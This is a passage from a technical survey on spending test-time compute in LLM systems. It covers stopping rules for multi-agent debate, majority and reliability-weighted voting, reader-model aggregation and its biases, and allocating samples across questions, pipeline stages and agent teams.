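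Debate makes this worse, because agents can come to agree by copying. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found agents settling on an answer too early, without checking it, in 1,913 transcripts. In 1,053 of these, agents either agreed because others had or treated the consensus as evidence. A designer can reduce the problem by basing the stopping rule only on answers that agents wrote before reading one another's.

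*From Debate to Decision* (2026) instead stops when only one plausible answer is left. It keeps a set of plausible answers, calibrated on questions with known answers so that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. The system stopped on 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 52.6% of engineering questions. The 95% figure is an average over all questions, so accuracy could be lower on the questions where the system stops.

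An answer can also look stable before the reasoning behind it is finished. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly asked a model for its current answer while it worked on a problem. Stopping the first time three confident answers in a row matched saved an average of 3,301 tokens per problem, but accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 90.7% when the model finished. In debates, too, the majority answer can change in the next round. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which an agent finds an error in its earlier work after reading the others' reasoning, and the majority switches to a different answer.

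Rules calibrated on one task can fail on another. If the designer of the lead-of-four rule assumes that calls are right 70% of the time, but they are right only 55% of the time on a new task, the final answer is right 69% of the time instead of 96.7%, and each question takes about 15 calls instead of 9. The increase in calls is a useful warning because the designer can see it without knowing the right answers. Morandi suggests recalibrating when the share of debates that reach consensus moves by more than five points. If the agents share more errors on the new task, the problem is harder to notice, because they would agree sooner and the system would appear to be doing better.

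The earlier warning about tuning on test questions also applies to round limits. HCP-MAD scored 55.1% on GPQA with a limit of two rounds, 54.0% with four and 50.0% with six. These scores differ by at most ten of the 198 questions, so a limit chosen from them would partly reflect luck.

Designers can tune a stopping rule on logged answers when samples are independent. Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 answers per problem from each model and tested their rule by drawing from that collection, so trying another threshold took no new calls. A designer can do the same with a few hundred questions, choosing the threshold on half of them and measuring accuracy and compute use on the other half. For a debate, the designer can record every round up to the limit and replay each rule on the transcripts. The test should also compare the rule with the best fixed number of calls or rounds, chosen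 on the same half as the threshold.

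## Combining several answers into one

The best way to choose one answer from several depends on what the system can check and what information it has about each agent.

| Method | What it needs | Extra calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Answers that a program can match | None |
| Weighted vote | Matching answers and a record of how often each agent is right | None |
| Reader model | A model that can judge the reasoning, with room for it in its context window | Usually one to a few |
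| Consensus | Agents that discuss the question until enough of them agree | At least one round |
| Verifier | A test, proof checker or scoring model that can assess a single answer | One check per answer |

A majority vote is a good default. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no other way of counting the answers is more accurate when the agents are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The designer needs another method when some agents are better than others, when they share errors, or when their answers can't be matched to one another.

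### Weighting votes by reliability

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. An agent that is right 80% of the time answers A, and three agents that are each right 60% of the time answer B. A plain vote returns B. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance of getting these four votes is

0.8 × 0.4³ = 0.0512 if A is right, and 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.0432 if B is right.

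A is therefore right 0.0512 ÷ 0.0944 = 54% of the time, and the system should side with the single agent.

Each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the agent's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and the answer with the largest total wins. The strong agent's vote weighs ln 4 = 1.39. The other three weigh 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is the most accurate one possible when errors are independent and the accuracies are known.

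In this group, the weighted vote always returns the strong agent's answer, because the other three can't outweigh it even when they all agree. The weighted vote is right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a plain vote that settles ties by a coin toss. The designer could drop the three weaker agents without losing accuracy. Adding a fourth weak agent would let the weak agents overrule the strong one when all four agreed, but would raise accuracy only to 80.5%.

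The result changes with more options. With K options and wrong answers spread evenly among them, Ai and colleagues' weight is ln((K − 1)p ÷ (1 − p)). With four options, the strong agent's vote weighs 2.48 and the other three total 4.51, so B is now right 88% of the time. Agreement counts for more here because three independent agents rarely all pick the same one of three wrong options by chance. If one wrong option is more tempting than the others, they will agree on it more often, and the formula will give their votes too much weight.

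The weights depend on how accurate the accuracy estimates are. If the designer tests the strong agent on 20 questions, the estimate can easily be off by 9 points, which puts its weight anywhere from 0.90 to 2.08. At the low end, the three weaker agents would outvote it. An agent that got all of its five logged questions right would have an infinite weight and overrule all the others. A simple fix is to add one right and one wrong answer to every agent's record, which lowers this agent's weight to ln 6 = 1.79. For very small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyze the cautious weight p − ½, but it can't make full use of one very good agent. In the example, it gives the strong agent 0.3 and the other three 0.3 in total, which is a tie.

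Ai and colleagues estimate each model's accuracy without knowing any correct answers, from how often the models agree with each other. When errors are independent, a more accurate model agrees with the others more often. In a test with four models from different companies, weighting the votes raised accuracy over a plain vote from 72.2% to 73.7% on predicting which response people prefer, from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health program. On MMLU, the best single model did better, at 91.0%.

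### Weights when agents share errors

The three weaker agents' answers should count for less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. In the simple model of error correlation used earlier, they all give the same answer on a share ρ of questions and answer independently on the rest. The table shows the probability that the strong agent is right when all three weaker agents disagree with it.

| ρ among the weaker agents | Three agents against it | Five agents against it |
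| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 54% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 70% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, the three agreeing votes together weigh 0.62 instead of 1.22, or about half as much. With five weaker agents, a modest correlation is enough to reverse the decision. Five matching votes are slightly weaker evidence than three at ρ = 0.4, because a larger unanimous group is more likely to consist of copied votes.

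Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates based on how often agents agree. At ρ = 0.4, any two of the weaker agents agree on 71% of questions, while each agrees with the strong agent on only 56%. Assuming independence would give estimated accuracies of 83% for the weaker agents and 59% for the strong agent. A designer who suspects shared errors should therefore estimate accuracy from questions with known answers.

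Better weights barely helped in a test of nine models from seven families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked the models to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones by the effective-votes formula given earlier. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent votes would have been right 99.99% of the time. Across Kohli's four datasets, weighting by accuracy and Dawid–Skene, a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains why in theory, by proving that weighted votes can fall short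 of the best possible rule when judges' errors depend on each other.

### Voting against consensus

A system can let agents talk until they agree instead of counting their votes. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared four voting protocols with three consensus protocols, keeping everything else fixed. Three agents with different expert roles discussed each question. Under consensus, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the protocol. Under voting, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on their final solutions. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Llama 3, leaving out one voting protocol that often failed to reach a decision.

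| Test | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

With the smaller model, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tests but 13.2 points lower on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning, but the larger model's results support this only in part. With that model, the gap on MuSR disappeared and the gap on SQuAD remained. They attribute the MuSR gap to the smaller model's failure to follow the prompt under consensus. Some SQuAD questions have no answer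 in the passage, and with the smaller model, consensus did better on those while voting did better on the rest. A single 70B agent reasoning step by step beat both protocols on MuSR, scoring 66.8%, and on MMLU-Pro, scoring 60.8%.

Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, mostly because the rules did not allow voting before the third round. Approval voting, which lets an agent vote for as many solutions as it likes, ended without a decision on 59% of MMLU questions because agents tended to approve every solution.

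In the same study, making the agents more independent helped. Having every agent write its own first draft raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. Letting agents see only each other's previous solutions, with no conversation, raised it by 7.4 points.

### Why agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. At first, one answers A and the other two answer B. After reading each other's answers, all three choose A. As in the earlier example, an agent corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and abandons a right one 10% of the time.

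Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely to be right. Each agent first picks the right answer with probability 0.7, then keeps a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.8. The probability that an agent starts with A and keeps it is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if A is right and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if B is right, so seeing this multiplies the odds for A by 2.6. The probability that an agent switches from B to A is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if A is right and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if B is right, so seeing this multiplies the odds by 0.86. Each switch to A is therefore slight evidence against A. One agent that keeps A and two that switch to it make A 66% likely to be right, while three independent votes for A would make it 93% likely.

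In general, an agent that changes sides adds evidence for its new answer only if

a ÷ b > p ÷ (1 − p)

where a is the correction rate, b the corruption rate and p the agent's accuracy before reading. Here a ÷ b is 2 and p ÷ (1 − p) is 2.33. With the verifier described earlier, which blocks most bad changes, a ÷ b rises to 18 and a switch becomes strong evidence. The calculation treats the rates as fixed, although in practice they depend on what the agent reads. A designer can measure them in logged debates, or simply keep the first answers and count those.

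Discussion can also make agents less willing to object. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they accepted a final answer, those who could read the discussion challenged it less often (about 60% less on StrategyQA). Morandi expects some debates to start divided and drift toward a wrong answer, which a stopping rule can't prevent because it only determines when the debate ends.

### Outvoted minorities and overruled majorities

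A majority vote fails when the right answer is present but outvoted. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 220 competition mathematics problems. They tested four combinations of three open models, drawing three answers per problem from each model. On average, the right answer was among the nine answers for 83.6% of problems, and the vote chose it for 72.2%.

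A model that reads the answers might recover some of the missing 11.4 points, but it might also overrule a majority that was right. If V is the accuracy of the vote, C is the share of questions with a right answer in the pool, r is the share of right majorities that the reader keeps and s is the share of right minorities that it recovers, then

accuracy = rV + s(C − V)

| Method | Right majorities kept | Right minorities recovered | Accuracy by the formula |
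| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Answer of the most self-consistent model | 96.4% | 11.2% | 70.9% |
| Models check each answer and approve or reject it | 89.1% | 40.0% | 68.9% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 98.4% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

The approval method recovered two-fifths of the outvoted right answers but still did worse than a plain vote. The majority was right 6.3 times as often as an outvoted minority, so losing 1% of the right majorities cancels out recovering 6.3% of the right minorities. The more accurate the plain vote is, the smaller the share of right majorities a method can lose and still beat it.

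Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, found the same trade-off on GSM8K. A model that judged the full solutions chose the right answer in 89.6% of cases where the majority had it, but in only 6.7% of cases where a minority did. Their own system, AgentAuditor, chose the right answer in 97.3% and 65.4% of those cases, respectively. It arranges the solutions as a tree, finds the steps where they diverge and shows a judge only the next few steps of each branch. They trained the judge on cases where the number of supporters didn't reveal the right branch. Across four multi-agent systems and four tests, AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote on average. The gain on GSM8K was 3 to 4 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but less than one point with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored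 about 93%.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that reads all the solutions and writes a final one. It also warns that picking the answer that a reward model scores highest sometimes introduces more errors than it fixes.

Selecting among several answers can't help if none of them is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took majority votes over 16 responses to each of 150 competition problems and found that when the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from the responses. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Writing and running a program corrected more errors than it introduced at every threshold they tried, probably because running code adds information that the 16 responses didn't contain. If a task allows a check like this, best-of-N usually works better than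 any kind of vote.

### Bias in models that read the answers

A reader model can be swayed by how often an answer appears or how a solution is written. Lee and colleagues showed this by giving models an exact copy of a solution they had just rejected. The models then changed 56.2% of their wrong choices and 18.9% of their right ones, compared with 44.2% and 11.7% when they were asked again without the copy.

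Their method reduces the bias when a model makes its first choice, then uses it to test that choice:

1. If every model's most common answer is the same, the system returns it.
2. Otherwise it keeps one solution for each distinct answer and has a model rewrite them all in the same plain style. Each of three models then picks an answer. If they agree, the system returns it.
3. If they disagree, each model chooses again. If the rival answer with the most original support has a second solution, that solution is added, so the rival appears twice and the model's own answer once. If not, the model sees the same answers in reverse order.
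4. The system returns an answer that a majority chooses in this second pass, provided that at least one model chose it both times. If there is none, it counts the models' choices instead.

The second pass is useful because the models change wrong choices more often than right ones. When given a second solution for the rival answer, they changed 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their right ones.

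Lee and colleagues compared their method with a vote over more answers, so that the vote used at least as many tokens.

| Models | Vote | Tokens | Lee and colleagues' method | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 71.8% | 271,000 | 77.5% | 237,000 |
| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 74.4% | 273,000 | 77.6% | 239,000 |
| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 70.1% | 183,000 | 74.2% | 167,000 |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | 72.1% | 232,000 | 78.3% | 206,000 |

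It also beat repeated samples from the best single model by 1.8 to 4.3 points, even though the researchers picked that model after seeing the test results. This is unusually good evidence for a reader model, because the vote had the larger budget. But the models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, all the problems were mathematical, and the four groups share models and problems, so their results aren't independent.

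The method also improved the final answers of debate and mixture-of-agents, using a moderate amount of extra compute. In both, it runs when the final answers differ or when fewer than two agents gave the agreed answer before reading anyone else's. In debates, it also runs if an agent changed its answer in the last round. These conditions include cases of late agreement, which the calculation in the previous section suggests is doubtful.

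### Stopping and combining together

The best time to stop a debate depends on who picks the final answer. In *Meta-Moderator*, two agents debate for up to five rounds, and after each round a trained model either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer. In training, the model earned rewards for stopping when at least one agent had the right answer and for giving the right answer itself. The paper tested stopping and answering separately, using Llama 3.1 8B on 500 MMLU questions.

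| Who decides when to stop | Who picks the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 61.6% |
| Fixed length of three rounds | Trained model | 63.6% |
| Trained model | Majority vote | 62.4% |
| Trained model | Untrained judge | 62.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 67.2% |

The separate gains over the untrained model, 2.0 points and at most 0.8, add up to about half of the combined gain of 5.6. A likely reason is that with two agents, a vote can't settle a disagreement, so stopping as soon as one of them is right helps only if whatever picks the answer can tell which agent is right. A fixed length, meanwhile, makes the trained model answer in rounds where it would otherwise have continued. The full system and the trained model with a fixed length differ by only 18 questions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

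The trained model stopped earlier, and the right answer came up on fewer questions, but the model got fewer of those questions wrong. The right answer appeared before the end of the debate on 385 questions with the untrained model, which got 77 of them wrong, and on 351 questions with the trained model, which got 15 wrong. A designer who tunes a stopping rule with one aggregator should therefore tune it again after changing the aggregator.

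### What the aggregator costs

Counting votes takes almost no compute, but a reader model has to read every answer. For a 200-token question and N answers of 800 tokens each, it reads 200 + 800N tokens, and it writes another 800 if it produces a new answer of the same length. The table converts this usage into an equivalent number of independent samples, with output tokens priced at five times input tokens.

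| Answers read | Cost in tokens | Cost in money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.0 samples | 2.0 samples |
| 9 | 8.2 samples | 2.7 samples |
| 20 | 17.0 samples | 4.8 samples |

A comparison at equal tokens should therefore test nine answers plus a reader against a vote over 17 samples. If the reader is a larger model with ten times the price per token, reading nine answers costs as much money as 27 samples from the smaller model.

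The reader uses fewer tokens if it reads less. If the nine answers include only three distinct ones and the reader sees one solution for each, it uses 3.4 samples' worth of tokens instead of 8.2. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a judge that read full solutions used 1,762 tokens per question, a model that solved the question again after reading them used 2,046, and AgentAuditor used 973. *Meta-Moderator* adds one call to every round of two agents, which is 50% more calls unless the debate ends sooner. Calling the reader only when the answers disagree usually saves the most compute, because the answers to easy questions often already agree.

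## Dividing one budget among many questions

A system that serves many users can use the compute it saves on one question to answer another. Giving every question the same number of samples wastes compute on questions the model gets right on the first try and on questions it will never get right. Researchers who study allocation try to move that compute to the questions in between, where another attempt is most likely to change the result.

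### The greedy rule

Suppose a verifier can recognize a right answer, so that best-of-N solves a question if any of its samples is right. If each independent sample is right with probability p, then k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. One more sample changes the result only if the first k fail and it succeeds, so it adds

p(1 − p)^k

The greedy rule gives each new sample to the question where this value is largest. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gives the best possible split, because each extra sample on a question is worth less than the one before.

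Take nine samples and three questions, with p of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.02.

| Sample on the question | Easy (p = 0.95) | Medium (p = 0.30) | Hard (p = 0.02) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.950 | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| Second | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.020 |
| Third | 0.002 | 0.147 | 0.019 |
| Seventh | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Eighth | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The nine largest values are the first two in the easy column and the first seven in the medium column. A split of 2, 7 and 0 solves 1.92 questions on average, while giving each question three samples solves 1.72. The hard question gets its first sample only when the budget reaches eleven. It then gets eight samples in a row, because each failure lowers the value of the next one by only 2%. Damani and colleagues saw the same shift in their experiments, where small budgets went mostly to easy and medium questions and large ones mostly to hard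 questions.

The formula applies when the system fixes the split in advance. If the system instead checks each sample before drawing the next, another sample is worth p on an unsolved question, however many earlier ones failed, and nothing on a solved one.

| How the system uses nine samples | Needs to know p | Questions solved on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three samples for each question | No | 1.72 |
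| One sample for each unsolved question in turn | No | 1.87 |
| Greedy split, fixed in advance | Yes | 1.92 |
| Unsolved question with the highest p, until solved | Yes | 2.03 |

Dropping solved questions achieves about three-quarters of the greedy split's gain without estimating difficulty, but it takes longer because the system has to wait for each round of results.

The greedy rule is equivalent to setting one cutoff for all questions and drawing only the samples worth more than it. This cutoff is the Lagrange multiplier described earlier. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* applies one such cutoff across all questions and deliberately abandons those whose samples aren't worth enough to meet it. If some questions need longer answers, the designer should divide each sample's value by its token count before comparing it with the cutoff.

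### Votes and weak verifiers

Without a verifier, the value of another sample follows a different formula. For a two-way question, going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes the accuracy of the majority by

C(2m − 1, m) × (p(1 − p))^m × (2p − 1)

The last factor is negative when p is below one half, so extra votes lower accuracy on those questions however large the budget, as in the earlier example with answers that were right 40% of the time. The first two extra votes help most when p is about 0.79, where they add 9.6 points. At p = 0.55 they add only 2.5. Agreement alone doesn't show which questions have p below one half, because on a two-way question a model that is right 40% of the time agrees with itself as often as one that is right 60% of the time.

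Extra samples can also lead an imperfect verifier to select a wrong answer. Measured gains therefore depend on whether a study counts questions with at least one right answer among the samples (coverage) or questions where the system returned a right answer (accuracy).

### Predicting difficulty before answering

Snell, Lee and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting the amount of compute to each question can beat using a larger model. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind measured difficulty by sampling far more than the system would need to answer. They instead train a small predictor that estimates p from the model's internal state after it reads the question. Each prediction takes almost no compute, but to train the predictor for mathematics they drew 128 responses to each of 15,000 questions, or 1.9 million in all.

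They tested two ways of using the predictions. The batch version collects a set of questions and applies the greedy rule to all of them. The other version groups held-out questions by predicted difficulty, works out a budget for each group, and looks up the matching budget when a new question arrives.

| Task | Model | Result compared with equal samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition and school mathematics | Mathstral 7B | Same success with 25–50% less compute, at averages of eight samples or more |
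| Programming contests | StarCoder 15B | Better below eight samples; above that, the batch version fell behind |
| Chat | Gemma 7B | Same reward-model score with 0–10% less compute |

The mathematics experiment used a checker that had the right answers, so its savings are what a reliable verifier would allow. The chat result is weak because most questions gained little from extra samples. On a subset chosen to include only the questions whose scores varied most and least, the saving rose to 25–40%.

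The programming failure came from impossible problems. The model had no chance on half of the programming problems, and the predictor sometimes gave these a 1% chance. With a cutoff of 0.005, the greedy rule gives 12 samples to a question with p = 0.30 and 69 to one with p = 0.01. If the true chance is zero, all 69 are wasted. Grouping fixed most of this, because impossible problems shared a group, and therefore a budget, with others of very low probability. The grouped version beat giving every question equal samples at every budget.

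Misjudging the difficulty of solvable questions can be just as harmful. If the predictor in the three-question example swapped the medium and hard questions, the greedy split would solve 1.13 questions on average, compared with 1.72 for an equal split.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, study which estimates of p a designer can trust. They define p as the share of correct responses a model would give if it answered the same question indefinitely, and approximate it with 100 responses. A single response is a poor substitute. When p = 0.30, the first try is wrong 70% of the time, and a system that then assumed p = 0 would abandon a question that ten tries would almost always solve.

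The table gives the average squared error of three estimates on AIME questions (lower is better). "Stated confidence" is the chance of success the model gives when asked before it answers. A probe is a simple predictor trained on the model's internal state.

| Model | Random number | Stated confidence | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.246 | 0.213 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.280 | 0.409 | 0.058 |
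| gpt-oss-20b | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.097 |

Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was a worse estimate than a random number, while gpt-oss-20b's was better than the probe's. Adjusting Qwen3-8B's stated confidence using questions with known answers cut its error to 0.133. On 500 competition problems, Yang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b solved more when they allocated samples by either its stated confidence or the probe than when they split samples equally. A designer who can use a model only through a provider's API may therefore still be able to allocate samples by difficulty, but should first compare the model's stated confidence with its past accuracy.

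### Learning difficulty from the samples

A system can learn which questions are hard by trying them, without predicting their difficulty first. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which slot machine to play next. Each question is a machine, and drawing a response is a play. Their basic algorithm draws one response for every remaining question, stops sampling any question whose response scores above a threshold, and repeats until the budget runs out.

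They prove that solving every question with high probability takes a budget of roughly the sum of 1 ÷ p over the questions. An equal split needs roughly the number of questions times the largest 1 ÷ p, because every question gets as many samples as the hardest one needs. For the three questions above, these budgets are 54 and 150 samples. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors, and the proof assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes.

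The gains in their experiments depend heavily on what they count. Each figure below is for one average budget, and that budget differs between some of the figures.

| Test and model | Gain in coverage | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 points | 2.5 points |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
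| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 10.8 points | 3.3 points |

For a user who receives one answer, only the last column matters. The AIME test has 30 questions, so 3.3 points is one question. The results are stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where test suites decide whether an answer is right, so coverage and accuracy are the same. Gains there ranged from 6.5 to 10.0 points with an average of 8 or 16 samples, and an equal split needed two to four times the compute to match them. However, the same tests guided the sampling and graded the result, and few real programming tasks have such complete tests.

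Taking turns still wastes samples on impossible questions, which never close. Zuo and Zhu limit this with a cap on samples per question and a variant that favors questions whose responses differ from one another. On the hardest problems, they found that unsolvable questions often produced incomplete or badly formatted responses, which look alike, while solvable ones produced a wider range of answers. The variant did better than the basic algorithm on those problems.

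Checking after every round makes the system slow, so *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) uses only two rounds. It first draws the same number of responses to every prompt, scores them with a reward model and estimates the spread of scores for each prompt. It then divides the remaining budget with the greedy rule. Raman et al. prove that the rule extends from right-or-wrong answers to scores of any kind, because each extra sample also raises the expected best score by less than the one before.

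In their example, two prompts have per-sample success rates of 95% and 5%, and the budget is 50 samples. Splitting the samples equally solves the harder prompt 72% of the time. Drawing ten samples for each prompt and then giving the remaining 30 to whichever is still unsolved raises that to 87%.

The main experiments used batches of five prompts, with a budget of 120 responses per prompt. AdaBoN spent 90 of the 120 on exploration, which left only a quarter of the budget to reallocate among prompts. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, its total score beat the equal split's in a median of 54% to 62% of runs, where 50% would be a tie. It did about as well as equal splits with 20% more compute. These gains are modest, and they don't show that people would prefer the responses, because the same reward model guides the sampling and scores the results. The method also needs a batch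 of prompts and doesn't update its estimates during the second round.

All these methods take p as given. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) tries to raise it. After a warm-up round, the system stops working on the questions it has solved. In later rounds, it adds three similar questions, with the model's own latest responses to them, to the prompt for each open question. This covered more questions than only dropping solved ones on every combination of four models and five tests except GPT-5 Nano on a set of generated reasoning puzzles. Randomly chosen examples were less reliable and sometimes made results worse.

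In a separate test with equal numbers of samples on GPQA-Diamond, examples from similar questions raised coverage from 79.8% to 81.3% after four samples and from 85.9% to 87.9% after eight. This is weak evidence, because each question has four options and random guessing would cover 90% of them after eight tries. A majority-voting test on the same questions is more convincing because it measured accuracy, and the method still did better. Most of the experiments used the answer key to decide which questions were solved, but the method kept its advantage when the researchers used a reward model and flipped 5% of its verdicts. The examples also lengthen every prompt, which the main efficiency comparisons leave out because they count only output tokens.

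### Dividing a budget among the stages of one task

The same reasoning applies when one task passes through several stages, such as planning a program and then revising it. A stage's marginal return is how much quality improves when you spend one more cent on it. If one stage has a higher marginal return than another, moving money from the lower one to the higher one improves the result, so at the best split every funded stage has the same marginal return.

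Suppose we have nine cents to split between planning and revising. Planning can add up to 40 points of quality, and each cent spent on it adds half of the points still available. Revising can add up to 60 points, but it takes three cents to add half of the points still available.

| Planning | Revising | Total quality | Return on planning, points per cent | Return on revising, points per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
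| 4.5 cents | 4.5 cents | 77.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 80.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 75.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |

A one-cent budget should all go to planning, because every part of that cent returns more there than it would in revising.

*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies this to a real pipeline. Before the work starts, a language model estimates how many tokens each stage needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential, and how much the stage can contribute. A program turns these estimates into curves like those in the example and searches for the single price at which the stages' budgets add up to the total. One version adds the stages' contributions, and another multiplies them, so that a weak stage scales down the whole result.

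They tested it on 150 programming tasks with four stages: planning, breaking the task into parts, writing the code and refining it. With half the money the pipeline would spend without a limit, the multiplying version kept 94.4% of the unlimited quality. Asking the language model to divide the budget directly kept 88.1%. The difference came from the medium and hard tasks, where ZEBRA gave 60–66% of the budget to refining. The language model gave refining about half, whatever the difficulty.

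A much simpler method, which divides the budget in proportion to what each stage used in earlier unlimited runs, scored about one point below the multiplying version and level with the adding version. It is a sensible first choice for a designer who already has logs from the pipeline. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, ZEBRA beat the model's direct split by 9.5 points of retained quality but tied with an equal split across the three stages.

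ZEBRA's estimates also use compute. At the half budget, the call that produces them uses about a third as much compute as the budget allows, and Hamri and Talgam-Cohen report it separately in their main results. When they counted it toward the same budget, ZEBRA still beat the direct split at 80% of the compute used without a limit, but on HotpotQA at 50% its lead was no longer significant. The method makes sense for long tasks that use a lot of compute. *AgentTTS* (2025) replaces the estimated curves with trial runs, in which an agent proposes budgets for each stage, tries them on the actual task and uses the results to propose better ones. Trials avoid relying on a model's guess but use more compute before the system is ready.

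*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) divides the budget during the work instead of beforehand. A controller chooses whether to explore further steps, draw more samples or check answers, based on how uncertain the current answer is and how much each option should improve reliability. It checks selectively and stops early when it can. In tests with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, HotpotQA and programming, Patel reports lower costs than fixed-depth search, self-consistency or checking every answer, at the same reliability.

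Checking answers more times does not always improve performance. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that in two of its tests, checking every answer the maximum of nine times left performance 1.7 and 3.8 points below the best setting in hindsight. For verifiers that use a lot of compute, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) first ranks samples with a score that uses less. If higher-scoring samples are more likely to pass, its algorithm's expected compute use is within a constant factor of the best possible, even without any record of which questions were hard.

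### Questions that arrive late

Batch methods assume that all the questions are available at the start. If questions arrive one at a time and share a budget, an early one can use up the compute that later ones need. Suppose the three questions from the first example arrive with the hard one first, and the system works on each until it is solved. The hard question uses all nine samples at least 85% of the time, leaving none for an easy question that one sample would almost certainly solve. The system solves 0.41 questions on average. A cap of three samples per question brings the average back to 1.72.

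Zuo and Zhu use such a cap in a version for questions that arrive in sequence, and it did about as well as the version that sees all the questions at once. They report results over the whole set, which wouldn't show whether results were worse on late questions. Damani and colleagues avoid the problem with grouped budgets, which give a question the same number of samples whenever it arrives. The total can exceed the budget, though, if the new questions are harder than the ones used to set the groups.

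Maximizing the number of solved questions can also leave some users without an answer. Damani and colleagues let the system give a mathematics or programming question no samples and reply that it doesn't know, but they required at least one sample for each chat question. In the three-question example, guaranteeing every question one sample lowers the average number solved from 1.92 to 1.90.

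## Spending a large budget on one long task

Some tasks take agents hours and produce something a program can score, such as faster code or a proof that a checker accepts. Only the best attempt matters. A designer who has enough compute for 100 agents on one such task could run them separately, put them all in one team, or split them into several teams. The choice depends mostly on the average score of an attempt and how much scores vary between attempts.

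### Average score and spread

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, assume that the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On average, the best of N attempts then scores

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, and for large N it is roughly √(2 ln N). A budget of B agents pays for B ÷ k teams of k agents, so the best of those teams scores about

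μₖ + σₖ × √(2 ln(B ÷ k))

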